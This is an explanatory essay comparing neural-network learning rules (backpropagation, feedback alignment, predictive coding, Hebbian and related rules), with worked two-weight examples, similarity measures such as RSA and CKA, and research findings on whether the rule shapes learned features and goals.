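# Does the learning algorithm shape which representations and goals a neural network acquires?

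## What a learning rule is and what it could change

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are usually arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares the weights to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that the input produces inside the network.

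Training starts from random weights and an objective, a quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the average prediction error on a set of examples or the reward that an agent collects. The gradient of the objective consists of one number per weight, the rate at which the objective changes when that weight alone changes slightly. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the error by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is about 2, and lowering the weight slightly should reduce the error. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that should improve the objective, then computes the gradient again, repeating this for thousands or millions of steps.

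The hard part of training a neural network is working out how much a weight deep inside it contributed to an error at the output. Developers train nearly all large AI models with backpropagation, which computes the exact gradient by sending errors backward through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment instead sends the errors back through fixed random weights, predictive coding adjusts the neurons' activity before changing the weights, and a Hebbian rule changes a connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links. Evolution strategies perturb the weights at random and move toward the perturbations that score best. If all of these can produce a working network, does the choice among them affect which representations and goals the network acquires?

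### Five things that determine a trained network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The paper's "learning rule" also includes the starting weights and the step size, so asking what the rule itself does requires a narrower definition.

In a network that sorts photographs of animals, the architecture is the number of neurons and how they connect, the data are the labelled photographs, and the objective might be the average error on the labels. The learning rule determines how much each weight is responsible for an error, or how it should change on some other basis. The optimizer turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient, while Adam, the more common choice for large models, rescales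 the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. The learning rule and the optimizer together make up the training algorithm. Training also depends on chance, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Neuroscientists make a similar division. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026), citing earlier work by Richards and colleagues, treats architectures, objective functions and learning rules as hypotheses about circuits in the brain. These categories can overlap, though. A purely Hebbian rule need not depend on any stated error, so an experimenter who replaces backpropagation with one has probably changed the objective too.

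### Why the route can matter

Usually a great many settings of the weights fit the data, so the choice of training algorithm can affect which one training reaches. If only one setting fitted, the choice could affect only how fast training got there.

The smallest possible example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and no non-linear function. The hidden activation is the input times a weight *a*, and the output is the hidden activation times a weight *b*. Suppose an input of 1 should give an output of 8. Any pair with *a* × *b* = 8 then fits perfectly, such as 1 and 8, 2 and 4, or 80 and 0.1. If training starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and takes very small steps, backpropagation increases both weights equally until each is about 2.83. Feedback alignment, with a fixed backward weight of 0.5 where backpropagation uses *b*, stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 4. Both networks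 now multiply every input by 8, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them, but their hidden activations differ.

In this small example, the difference is only one of scale. Larger networks allow far more variation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by working out the complete set of error-minimizing weights for two-layer linear networks. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, they picked a solution whose hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. It solved the task as well as any other. They then took a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

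The analysis applies however the weights were found, so it shows that a learning rule could affect the representations, but not whether any actual rule does. It also gives a reason to expect agreement. Among all the perfect solutions, those with the smallest weights share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data fully determine. The solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights also share a single pattern. Two quite different rules that both favoured small weights would therefore produce matching representations. In these networks, favouring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs would not lead to a shared pattern in the same way.

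The same reasoning applies to the optimizer. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after the other. Starting from the same weights, the network learned representations that occupied fewer dimensions with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, than with SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam). They present their examples as close to thought experiments, which seems appropriate for networks this small.

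### Features, behaviour and goals

The mildest effect a learning rule could have is to change only a network's internal features. Two networks trained with different rules would then give the same answer to every input but compute it from different intermediate quantities. A user would not notice the difference, but someone examining the networks' internals would.

Networks can also give the same outputs on all the training examples but different outputs on new ones. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass. One learning rule might favour a network that responds to the cow's outline, and another might favour a network that responds to the green of the grass. The two networks would respond differently to a photograph of a cow on a beach.

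Networks can differ in their answers without differing in their goals. A classifier that mislabels a cow on a beach has failed at its task, whereas an agent with an unintended goal may still act competently but bring about the wrong result. "Goal" here can mean either a behavioural goal, which is the outcome a network's behaviour consistently brings about in new situations, or an internal target, which is something inside the network that represents an outcome and steers behaviour toward it.

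A behavioural goal does not prove that there is an internal target. Suppose a robot has a light sensor on each side, each wired to the opposite wheel so that more light makes that wheel turn faster. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left. The robot will drive to the lamp wherever it is in the room. Reaching the lamp is its behavioural goal by any reasonable test, yet no part of the machine represents the lamp's position or having arrived. A second robot computes the lamp's coordinates from a camera image, stores them, and steers to reduce the distance. In a lit room the two robots may behave identically. If the lamp is switched off halfway, the camera robot continues to the stored position, but the wired robot no longer has a signal to steer by. Changing the stored coordinates would also send the camera robot somewhere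 else, whereas the wired robot has no coordinates to change. To establish an internal target, an experimenter has to find a situation in which the candidate mechanisms would behave differently, or alter the supposed target directly. Theories of how training selects goals often concern internal targets, while most experiments measure behaviour.

This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because most of what researchers know about features and goals in large models comes from networks trained by backpropagation. How far that knowledge extends depends on what caused those features to form. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim of universality, that all models necessarily converge on the same basic computational elements, from a weak claim, that similar features emerge given the same task, dataset and architecture.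 The weak claim does not include the learning rule among its conditions. If it should, a method for detecting deception in today's models could fail on a system trained in another way, and arguments from human brains to AI systems (or back) would need more support than a shared task. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues conclude from brain data that deep networks and the brain may share similar representational content while probably relying on fundamentally different mechanisms to learn it.

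### Measuring whether two representations are alike

Comparing representations is awkward, because neuron 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, let alone in a brain. The usual way round this is to compare relations between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set it out, records the activity pattern for each input, computes the distance between every pair of patterns, and then checks how well the distances in one system agree with those in another. Here are three made-up networks, each with two hidden neurons, and their activations for three pictures:

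| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Car | (−2, 0) | (0, −4) | (1, −1) |
| Distance cat–dog | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Distance cat–car | 3.2 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Distance dog–car | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

Network B's activations are network A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, although the two sets look unrelated. In both networks, the activations for the cat and the dog are close together and those for the car are far from either, and the distances between pairs of items in A and B have a correlation of 1. In network C, the cat is near the car, and the distances correlate with A's at −0.5.

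Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does a similar job with a different formula. Write the activations of one network as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, subtract each column's average, and do the same for the other network to get Y. The linear version of the score, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended for neural networks, is

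CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The columns in the example already average zero. For A and B the score is 1. For A and C it is 28 / (√40 × √40) = 0.7.

The same pair of networks scores −0.5 on one measure and 0.7 on the other, CKA. With so few inputs, and activity spread out as it is here, CKA cannot fall below 0.6 however the networks arrange the pictures. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of inputs and don't have this problem, but it is a good reason not to read a raw score as a percentage of agreement.

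CKA does work for its intended purpose of matching corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of one image network from different random starts, then tried to find each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar layer. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression. But CKA ignores the role of single neurons. The first neuron separates the animals from the car in network A and the second neuron does in network B, yet the score is a perfect 1. CKA and RSA also don't reliably track function. When Braun and colleagues moved at random among equally good solutions to one task, RSA scores changed unpredictably unless a constraint, such as small weights, fixed the representations.

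### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that networks trained by two different rules turn out dissimilar. The rule is one explanation, and there are duller ones.

Two networks may also differ because one of them hardly learned the task. In *Biological Plausibility and Representational Alignment of Feedback Alignment in Convolutional Networks*, Lance and Kieu (2026) trained the same image network in five ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Backpropagation reached 75.8% accuracy, while two forms of plain feedback alignment reached 35.8% and 40.1%. In the last layer, CKA between these weak networks and the backpropagation network was below 0.1. Two modified versions, whose backward weights copy the signs of the forward weights, reached 74.3% and 75.7% accuracy, and their second-layer CKA with the backpropagation network was 0.94 and 0.93. A network that gets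 most pictures wrong would look different from a good one whatever rule had trained it, so the low scores don't establish that plain feedback alignment itself leads to different features. Comparing networks at the same accuracy removes this ambiguity. If a rule can't match backpropagation, an experimenter can choose an easier task or stop backpropagation early, at the weaker network's accuracy.

High similarity also needs to be checked against an untrained network with random weights, because the architecture can produce some similarity before any learning happens. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained image network matched human brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the same network did after backpropagation. Without the untrained network in the comparison, a reader could easily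 have credited the trained network's match to learning.

The random seed can also change the representations a network learns. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%, yet in the deep layers the distances between one network's representations of pictures explained only 44% of the variance in another's. Training on entirely different photographs of the same categories produced about as large a gap. Using Euclidean instead of correlation distance raised the final-layer figure from 44% to 74%. In *Visual perception of liquids*, however, 100 networks with different starting weights and training sequences converged on very similar activity, as measured by CKA. The size of the seed effect evidently depends on the task, the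 layer and the measure, so each study has to estimate its own. A gap between two rules is interesting if it exceeds the gap between two runs of the same rule. Lance and Kieu could not make that comparison because they gave all their models the same seed.

The other determinants also have to stay fixed, and the optimizer is the easiest one to leave uncontrolled. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) includes an untrained condition and five seeds for each rule, which many studies lack. But its backpropagation networks use Adam, while its feedback alignment networks use SGD with momentum at a different learning rate, so a difference between them could come from the optimizer as easily as from the rule.

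## How backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and Hebbian rules change weights

In most of these rules, the change to a weight is the product of the sending neuron's activation and a signal at the receiving neuron. The rules differ mainly in where that signal comes from.

The earlier linear network with one hidden neuron is enough to show the differences. Its two weights are now called w₁ and w₂, so the hidden activation is h = w₁x and the prediction is w₂w₁x. The input x and the target y are both 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. The hidden activation is therefore 0.5, the prediction is 0.2, and the error e (target minus prediction) is 0.8. The objective is half the squared error, and the first update uses a step size of 1.

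### Backpropagation

Backpropagation starts with a forward pass, which computes and stores every activation. It then works out an error signal δ for each neuron. At a linear output with squared error, δ is simply e. For each earlier layer ℓ,

δ_ℓ = f′(a_ℓ) × (W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ δ_{ℓ+1}).

Here W_{ℓ+1} holds the weights from layer ℓ to the next layer, and the superscript T means that the same weights now act in the reverse direction. The total input to each neuron is a_ℓ, and f′ is the slope of the non-linear function at that point. With step size η, the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes by

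Δw_ij = η δ_i h_j.

In the example, w₂ changes by e × h = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The hidden neuron's error signal is w₂ × e = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and since x is 1, w₁ also changes by 0.32. The new prediction is 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656.

With very small steps, the difference w₁² − w₂² stays at its starting value of 0.09 because each weight changes in proportion to the other. Training stops when w₁w₂ = 1, near w₁ = 1.02 and w₂ = 0.98.

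Backpropagation takes little computation. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (Zahid, Guo and Fountas, 2023) estimates that the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. But backpropagation is hard to use as an explanation of how brains learn, because the change to w₁ depends on w₂. In a deep network, the change to a weight depends on all the weights along every path from that connection to the output. A brain doing this would need backward connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem.

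### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues proposed a way around weight transport in 2016. Feedback alignment keeps the whole procedure except that a fixed random matrix B takes the place of the reversed forward weights:

δ_ℓ = f′(a_ℓ) × (B_{ℓ+1} δ_{ℓ+1}).

Suppose the backward weight in the example is −1. The change to w₂ is still 0.40, since the output layer receives the true error. But the hidden neuron's signal is now −1 × 0.8, so w₁ changes by −0.80, in the wrong direction.

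With small steps, the prediction at first gets worse, falling from 0.2 to about −0.21 as w₁ becomes negative. The change to w₂ is e × h, so once the hidden activation h is negative, w₂ starts to fall and eventually becomes negative too. The backward weight of −1 then has the same sign as the forward weight, and both updates reduce the error. Training ends near w₁ = −1.53 and w₂ = −0.65.

The forward weight now has the same sign as the arbitrary backward weight, which is the alignment in the rule's name. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for the rule to work, which is that eᵀWBe must be positive on average, where e is the vector of output errors, W the forward weights and B the backward weights. In the example, this quantity starts negative and ends positive.

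The resulting network computes the same function as the one trained with backpropagation, but its hidden neuron has the opposite sign. Neither RSA (with distances compared by correlation) nor CKA would detect the reversal, but recordings of that neuron would show its activity rising in one network when it falls in the other.

Feedback alignment does not, in general, follow the gradient of any objective. If it did, the effect of w₂ on the change to w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the change to w₂. At the starting weights, the first effect is 0.5 and the second is 0.6, whereas with backpropagation both are 0.6.

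Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, each through its own fixed random matrix:

δ_ℓ = f′(a_ℓ) × (B_ℓ e).

No layer then has to wait for the layer after it. With one hidden layer, as in the example, direct and ordinary feedback alignment are identical. In deeper networks, the direct form avoids passing an error through one random matrix after another, which Lv and colleagues say makes such networks easier to train.

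Sign-matching variants give each backward weight the sign of the corresponding forward weight, but not its size. In the example, the backward weight would be +1 and w₁ would change by 0.80. Small steps would end near w₁ = 1.12 and w₂ = 0.90, with the same signs as under backpropagation. These variants bring back a little weight transport, since each backward connection has to track one bit of information about a forward weight, its sign. Matching the signs seems to matter a good deal, because the two modified versions that nearly matched backpropagation's accuracy in Lance and Kieu's experiment both used sign matching.

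### Predictive coding

Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, sets out the standard form of predictive coding, which begins with an energy, the sum of the squared prediction errors at all layers:

F = ½ Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − f(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1})‖².

Each layer's activity is compared with what the layer before it predicts. During training the input stays fixed at the data and the output at the target, while the hidden activity can move. For the two-weight network the energy is

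F = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)².

The hidden activation usually starts at its forward-pass value, here 0.5. It then moves downhill on the energy, at a rate proportional to

−(h − w₁x) + w₂(y − w₂h).

The first term moves h toward the value predicted from the input, and the second moves it toward the value that would make the output match the target. At the start the first term is zero and the second is 0.32, so h rises. The two terms cancel at h = 0.9/1.16, or about 0.776, leaving a prediction error of 0.276 at the hidden neuron and 0.690 at the output.

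Only now do the weights change, each in proportion to the error at its receiving end, ε_i, and the activity at its sending end:

Δw_ij = η ε_i f′(a_i) h_j.

So w₁ changes by 0.276 × 1 = 0.276, and w₂ by 0.690 × 0.776 = 0.535. After this step w₁ is 0.776, so the same input now directly produces the hidden activation that the network had reached by relaxing.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this order of events prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to sound, including connections shared with the path to smell, so the bear will expect the smell less the next time it sees a river. In predictive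 coding, the hidden activity first drops to match the missing sound. This creates an error at the smell output, and the weights leading there grow to compensate.

Each weight change depends only on quantities at the two neurons that the weight connects. But the relaxation still uses w₂ in both directions. Zahid and colleagues call this weight symmetry and consider it a milder problem than weight transport, because the two connections join the same pair of neurons. A simple Hebbian process could plausibly keep them equal.

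Predictive coding does follow an objective, though not the squared error itself. Innocenti proves that for a linear network the relaxed energy is the squared error, rescaled by an amount that depends on the weights. For the two-weight network it is

F* = ½(y − w₂w₁x)² / (1 + w₂²).

Differentiating this gives exactly the changes of 0.276 and 0.535. w₂ moves much further than under backpropagation because a larger w₂ increases the denominator, which lowers the energy in addition to any improvement in the prediction. The energy is zero wherever the squared error is zero, so the perfect solutions are the same as under backpropagation. Small steps lead to about w₁ = 0.98 and w₂ = 1.02, almost exactly backpropagation's two values swapped.

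### Hebbian rules

The plain Hebbian rule multiplies the activations at the two ends of a connection:

Δw_ij = η h_i h_j.

In the example, w₁ changes by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the target y, so the change would be the same for any y. An experimenter can introduce the target by holding the output neuron at y, which increases the change to w₂ from 0.1 to 0.5 but leaves the change to w₁ at 0.5.

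The next updates take w₁ from 1 to 2 and then to 4. Strong connections produce strong activity, which strengthens the connections further. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) notes that this feedback eventually drives many weights to infinity. For a linear neuron, the rule performs gradient ascent on half the square of the neuron's activation, an objective with no maximum.

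Oja's rule adds a term that shrinks the weights as activity grows:

Δw_ij = η h_i (h_j − h_i w_ij).

The first change to w₁ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375, and growth stops at w₁ = 1. With many inputs centred on zero, a single linear neuron trained this way with small steps ends up with a weight vector of length one that points in the direction in which the inputs vary most, called the first principal component. The rule therefore optimizes an objective about the statistics of the inputs and still does not use the target. Applied to both weights in the example, it would end with a prediction of 1, which is correct here, but it would also predict 1 if the target were 5.

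Lv and colleagues give a different stabilized rule, Δw_ij = η h_i (h_j − w_ij), which pulls the weights toward the input pattern. If a unit's only input is always 2, its weight would settle at 1 under Oja's rule and at 2 under this one. Two networks that are both called "Hebbian" can therefore learn different things from the same data.

Error-modulated Hebbian rules, also called three-factor rules, multiply the two activations by a further signal M, such as an error or a reward:

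Δw_ij = η M h_i h_j.

If M is the output error of 0.8, the rule changes w₁ by 0.40 and w₂ by 0.08, and the prediction improves. If w₂ had started at −0.4, the prediction would be −0.2 and the error 1.2. The rule would then change w₁ by +0.60 and w₂ by −0.12, and the prediction would worsen to about −0.57. This version does not reliably reduce the error because a single number broadcast to the whole network contains no information about the sign of w₂. Other versions add random noise to the activity and reinforce the fluctuations that precede a better result. These can follow the gradient of the expected reward on average, but their individual updates are noisy.

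The third factor can also be specific to each neuron. Zahid and colleagues point out that biological proposals for feedback alignment usually take this form, so the families overlap. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) treats many classical rules as low-order polynomials in the weight and the activity of the two neurons it connects. The method learns the coefficients so that the local updates together serve a chosen global objective.

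### Equilibrium propagation and forward-forward

*Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2017) introduced a rule for networks whose connections run both ways with equal weights. The network first settles with its output free, then settles again while a weak force of strength β nudges the output toward the target. Each weight changes in proportion to (1/β) × (h_i h_j after the nudge − h_i h_j before it), where h here is a neuron's output. The change therefore depends only on the activity of the two connected neurons, measured at two moments. As β shrinks to zero, the rule becomes exact gradient descent on the squared error of the free prediction. That prediction differs from the feedforward network's because the output also feeds back to the hidden neuron. With the example's weights and linear neurons, this feedback raises the free prediction from 0.2 to 0.238, and the first weight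 changes are 0.363 and 0.626. The rule is related to contrastive Hebbian learning, which holds the output fully at the target in its second phase.

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data and the other uses "negative" data, such as a picture of a digit combined with the wrong label. Each layer has its own objective of making the sum of its squared activations high on real data and low on negative data. For neurons that output either zero or their total input, the weight change is proportional to h_i h_j, positive on real data and negative on negative data, with a size that depends on the layer's total activity. The algorithm rescales the activations to a standard length between layers, because otherwise a later layer could distinguish real from negative data by the size of its input alone.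 The target enters only as part of the input, so the two-weight example has no direct equivalent.

For the rules that do apply to the feedforward example, the results are:

| Rule | First change to w₁ | First change to w₂ | Weights after many small steps | What the change to w₁ depends on, besides x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.02, 0.98 | Output error and w₂ |
| Feedback alignment (backward weight −1) | −0.80 | 0.40 | −1.53, −0.65 | Output error and the backward weight |
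| Sign-matching | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.12, 0.90 | Output error and the sign of w₂ |
| Predictive coding | 0.276 | 0.535 | 0.98, 1.02 | Error at the hidden neuron after relaxation |
| Plain Hebbian (free output) | 0.50 | 0.10 | Grow without limit | Hidden activation |
| Oja (free output) | 0.375 | 0.084 | 1, 1 | Hidden activation and w₁ |

### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz (2017) first showed that a predictive coding network could approximate backpropagation using local weight changes. The approximation requires hidden activity to start at its forward-pass values and stay very close to them. One way to do this is to make the output error count far less than the hidden errors, then scale the weight changes back up. Zahid and colleagues report that Whittington and Bogacz used a factor of 100 in a small network. With that factor in the two-weight example, h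 relaxes only to 0.503 instead of 0.776. The rescaled weight changes are 0.319 and 0.402, compared with 0.32 and 0.40 under backpropagation. The match becomes exact only as the factor goes to infinity.

Millidge and colleagues explain why this works, and their explanation also covers equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning. They divide the energy into an internal part and a part that comes from the output error. When the network has settled without a target, the internal part is at a minimum and exerts no pull on the hidden activity h. If a target then appears, h at first follows the gradient of the output error alone. In the example, h starts moving at a rate of 0.32, which is backpropagation's error signal. As h moves further, the internal part starts to pull it back, and the match with backpropagation gets worse. A rule can therefore reproduce backpropagation either by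 using the first instant of the movement or by making the whole movement tiny.

A third route changes the algorithm by holding the predictions and slopes at their forward-pass values while the activity relaxes, which is called the "fixed prediction assumption". The hidden error in the example then settles at w₂ × 0.8 = 0.32, and the update to w₂ uses the original activation of 0.5, giving 0.40. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, proved that with a relaxation step size of 1 this version computes the exact gradients after as many iterations as the network has layers. He also showed that each layer's error changes only once during those iterations, in the order that backpropagation would compute it, so the algorithm performs backpropagation plus redundant steps.

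Outside the limiting cases, standard predictive coding is not equivalent to backpropagation. For the two to agree exactly, the hidden activity would have to stay at its forward-pass values, but then the hidden errors would be zero and the hidden weights would not change. Agreement is therefore guaranteed only where backpropagation's updates are also zero. In Rosenbaum's five-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits, the updates resembled the true gradients in the last two layers but differed substantially in the first two, even after more than 100 relaxation steps. The network still reached accuracy similar to that of backpropagation.

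The confusion comes partly from the title of a 2020 paper, *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*. The paper extended the fixed-prediction version to networks of any structure. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *[LINK] Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, quoted another writer's claim that the paper "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field". The blogger was less excited and admitted knowing almost nothing about backpropagation, but took this line of research as some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence are more alike than people had thought.

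The inference that the brain uses backpropagation combines two premises, that the brain uses predictive coding and that predictive coding is backpropagation. No single version of predictive coding supports both. The standard version has a long history as a theory of the brain, but it does not compute backpropagation's gradients. The fixed-prediction version does, but Zahid and colleagues show that it no longer performs the probabilistic inference that motivated the theory. Evidence that the brain uses the standard version is therefore not evidence that it uses the fixed-prediction version.

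Different updates do not necessarily produce different features. In the two-weight network, predictive coding's first change to w₂ is a third larger than backpropagation's, yet the two rules' final values for each weight are within 5% of each other. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether the rules also produce similar weights in larger networks.

### How large a network each rule has trained

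Backpropagation can train language models on trillions of words and word fragments, a scale that none of the alternatives has approached. For the other rules, the usual test of scale is still ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Zahid and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both note that plain feedback alignment works in shallow networks but falls well behind backpropagation in deeper image networks. Direct feedback alignment has also trained a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained one on film dialogue with an optical device in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback*. Optical hardware suits this rule because the backward weights are random and never change.

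Predictive coding has improved quickly since 2021, when Rosenbaum's strict version failed to train a six-layer network with 4.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, the error rising as training went on. The fixed-prediction version succeeded on the same network but took 848 seconds, or 300 with the minimum number of steps, while backpropagation took 58. By 2025, Innocenti could train networks of more than 100 layers using a rescaled version called μPC, though only on simple classification tasks. Innocenti estimates that, because of the relaxation, predictive coding still takes orders of magnitude more computation than backpropagation on standard graphics processors. Zahid and colleagues show that some delay is unavoidable, because an error has to travel back one layer per relaxation step.

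The largest image result comes from *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026), which trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues believe this is the first demonstration of either predictive coding networks or equilibrium propagation at ImageNet scale. Scellier and Bengio's original experiments in 2017 used networks of one to three hidden layers on handwritten digits, with 2% to 3% error on new examples.

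The evidence on Hebbian rules is more limited and harder to interpret. In the Hebbian networks that Lv and colleagues describe, gradients train the final classification layer, so a good score does not show that a Hebbian rule learned the whole task. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* reports that hand-designed local rules have succeeded on harder problems and deeper networks in specific settings, but that they typically rely on small auxiliary networks to produce the updates. Hinton's first tests of forward-forward used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

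The biggest predictive coding networks also came from methods that are closely related mathematically to backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation approaches the exact gradient as its nudge shrinks, and Innocenti proves a limit in which μPC converges to backpropagation. If a large network trained by one of these methods learned features familiar from backpropagation, that might be because its updates were nearly the same as backpropagation's. The standard form of predictive coding, in which activity changes a lot before the weights do, would remain untested at that size.

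## Mathematical results on the features each rule learns

In the two-weight network, rules could differ only in how they split the same product between the two weights. With more hidden neurons, rules can also differ in which inputs the hidden layer treats as alike. Linear networks are again the easiest to analyse. They can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, but because the layers multiply each other, their training still shows plateaus, sudden drops in error and other behaviour seen in ordinary networks.

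### A plane of learning rules

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, trained a small linear network with learning rules drawn from a continuous plane. The network has eight inputs, one for each item (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon), 32 hidden neurons, and 15 outputs for properties such as having roots or being able to fly. Only one input is active at a time, so the network can learn which items are alike only from their properties. These form a hierarchy that separates plants from animals, then trees from flowers and birds from fish, and finally individual items such as oak and pine.

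The horizontal coordinate of the plane, γ, is the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. The hidden activity is W₁x + γW₂ᵀŷ when the network produces its own output ŷ, and W₁x + γW₂ᵀy when the experimenter holds the output at the correct answer y. The weights change according to the difference between the Hebbian updates in these two states, which works out to

ΔW₁ ∝ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

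ΔW₂ ∝ (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂.

The vertical coordinate, η, adds an unsupervised term to the first layer only. The term is Oja's rule when η is positive. When η is negative, the term is an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between neurons that are active together.

| Rule | γ | η |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Approaches 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 0 |
| Quasi-predictive coding | −1 | 0 |
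| Hebbian (plus gradient descent) | Approaches 0 | Positive |
| Anti-Hebbian (plus gradient descent) | Approaches 0 | Negative |

The feedback strength γ does not appear in the first equation, so it affects the first layer only by changing W₂. In the two-weight example, the first change to w₁ is 0.32 for any γ, while the first change to w₂ is 0.784 for contrastive Hebbian learning and 0.016 for quasi-predictive coding. With small steps, the final values of w₁ and w₂ are about 0.83 and 1.20 for contrastive Hebbian learning, 1.49 and 0.67 for quasi-predictive coding, and 1.02 and 0.98 for backpropagation.

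Standard predictive coding changed w₂ by more than backpropagation did, but the quasi version changes it by much less, so results for this point on the plane tell us little about standard predictive coding.

Networks in a large region of the plane reached zero training error, including at every value of γ that Cao and colleagues show with η at zero. But their hidden layers differed. When γ was negative, the distances between items mostly reflected the difference between plants and animals. As γ increased, finer differences such as oak versus pine became more prominent.

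This happens because the extra term in ΔW₂ depends on the square of the target, so it has the most effect on the strongest distinctions in the data, which here are the broad ones. Suppose one distinction has a strength of 3, another has a strength of 1, and all weights start very small. After training with gradient descent, the stronger distinction is about 1.7 times as large as the weaker one in the hidden layer. The ratio is 1.2 with γ = 1 and 2.9 with γ = −1.

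Gradient descent from tiny weights splits each distinction equally between the two layers, and this equal split is also the solution with the smallest weights. Braun and colleagues showed that all such solutions have the same pattern of similarities, and a non-zero γ leads training away from that pattern.

The order of learning differed too. Under gradient descent, the network learned the broad categories first, and its error fell in four distinct stages. With quasi-predictive coding, it learned all but the finest level at about the same time. In the example with strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger distinction initially grows three times as fast as the weaker one under gradient descent, but only 1.5 times as fast with γ = −1.

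Strong Hebbian learning also quickly reached zero error, but the hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy. The Hebbian term had produced most of the change in the first layer, so the task was learned mainly in the second. This result depends heavily on the inputs. An unsupervised rule cannot discover that a robin resembles a canary if their inputs have nothing in common, but it might if the inputs were photographs, in which birds look alike. Cao and colleagues chose uninformative inputs so that any hierarchy in the hidden layer had to come from the targets. They do not claim that Hebbian learning never finds hierarchies.

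These hidden differences can affect behaviour. In one test, networks learned that an oak has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. A network trained with gradient descent extended the property to other items according to the hierarchy. A network trained with γ = 1 and a small anti-Hebbian term (η = −0.001) had learned opposing hidden patterns for oak and pine, and its generalizations did not follow the hierarchy even at the end of training.

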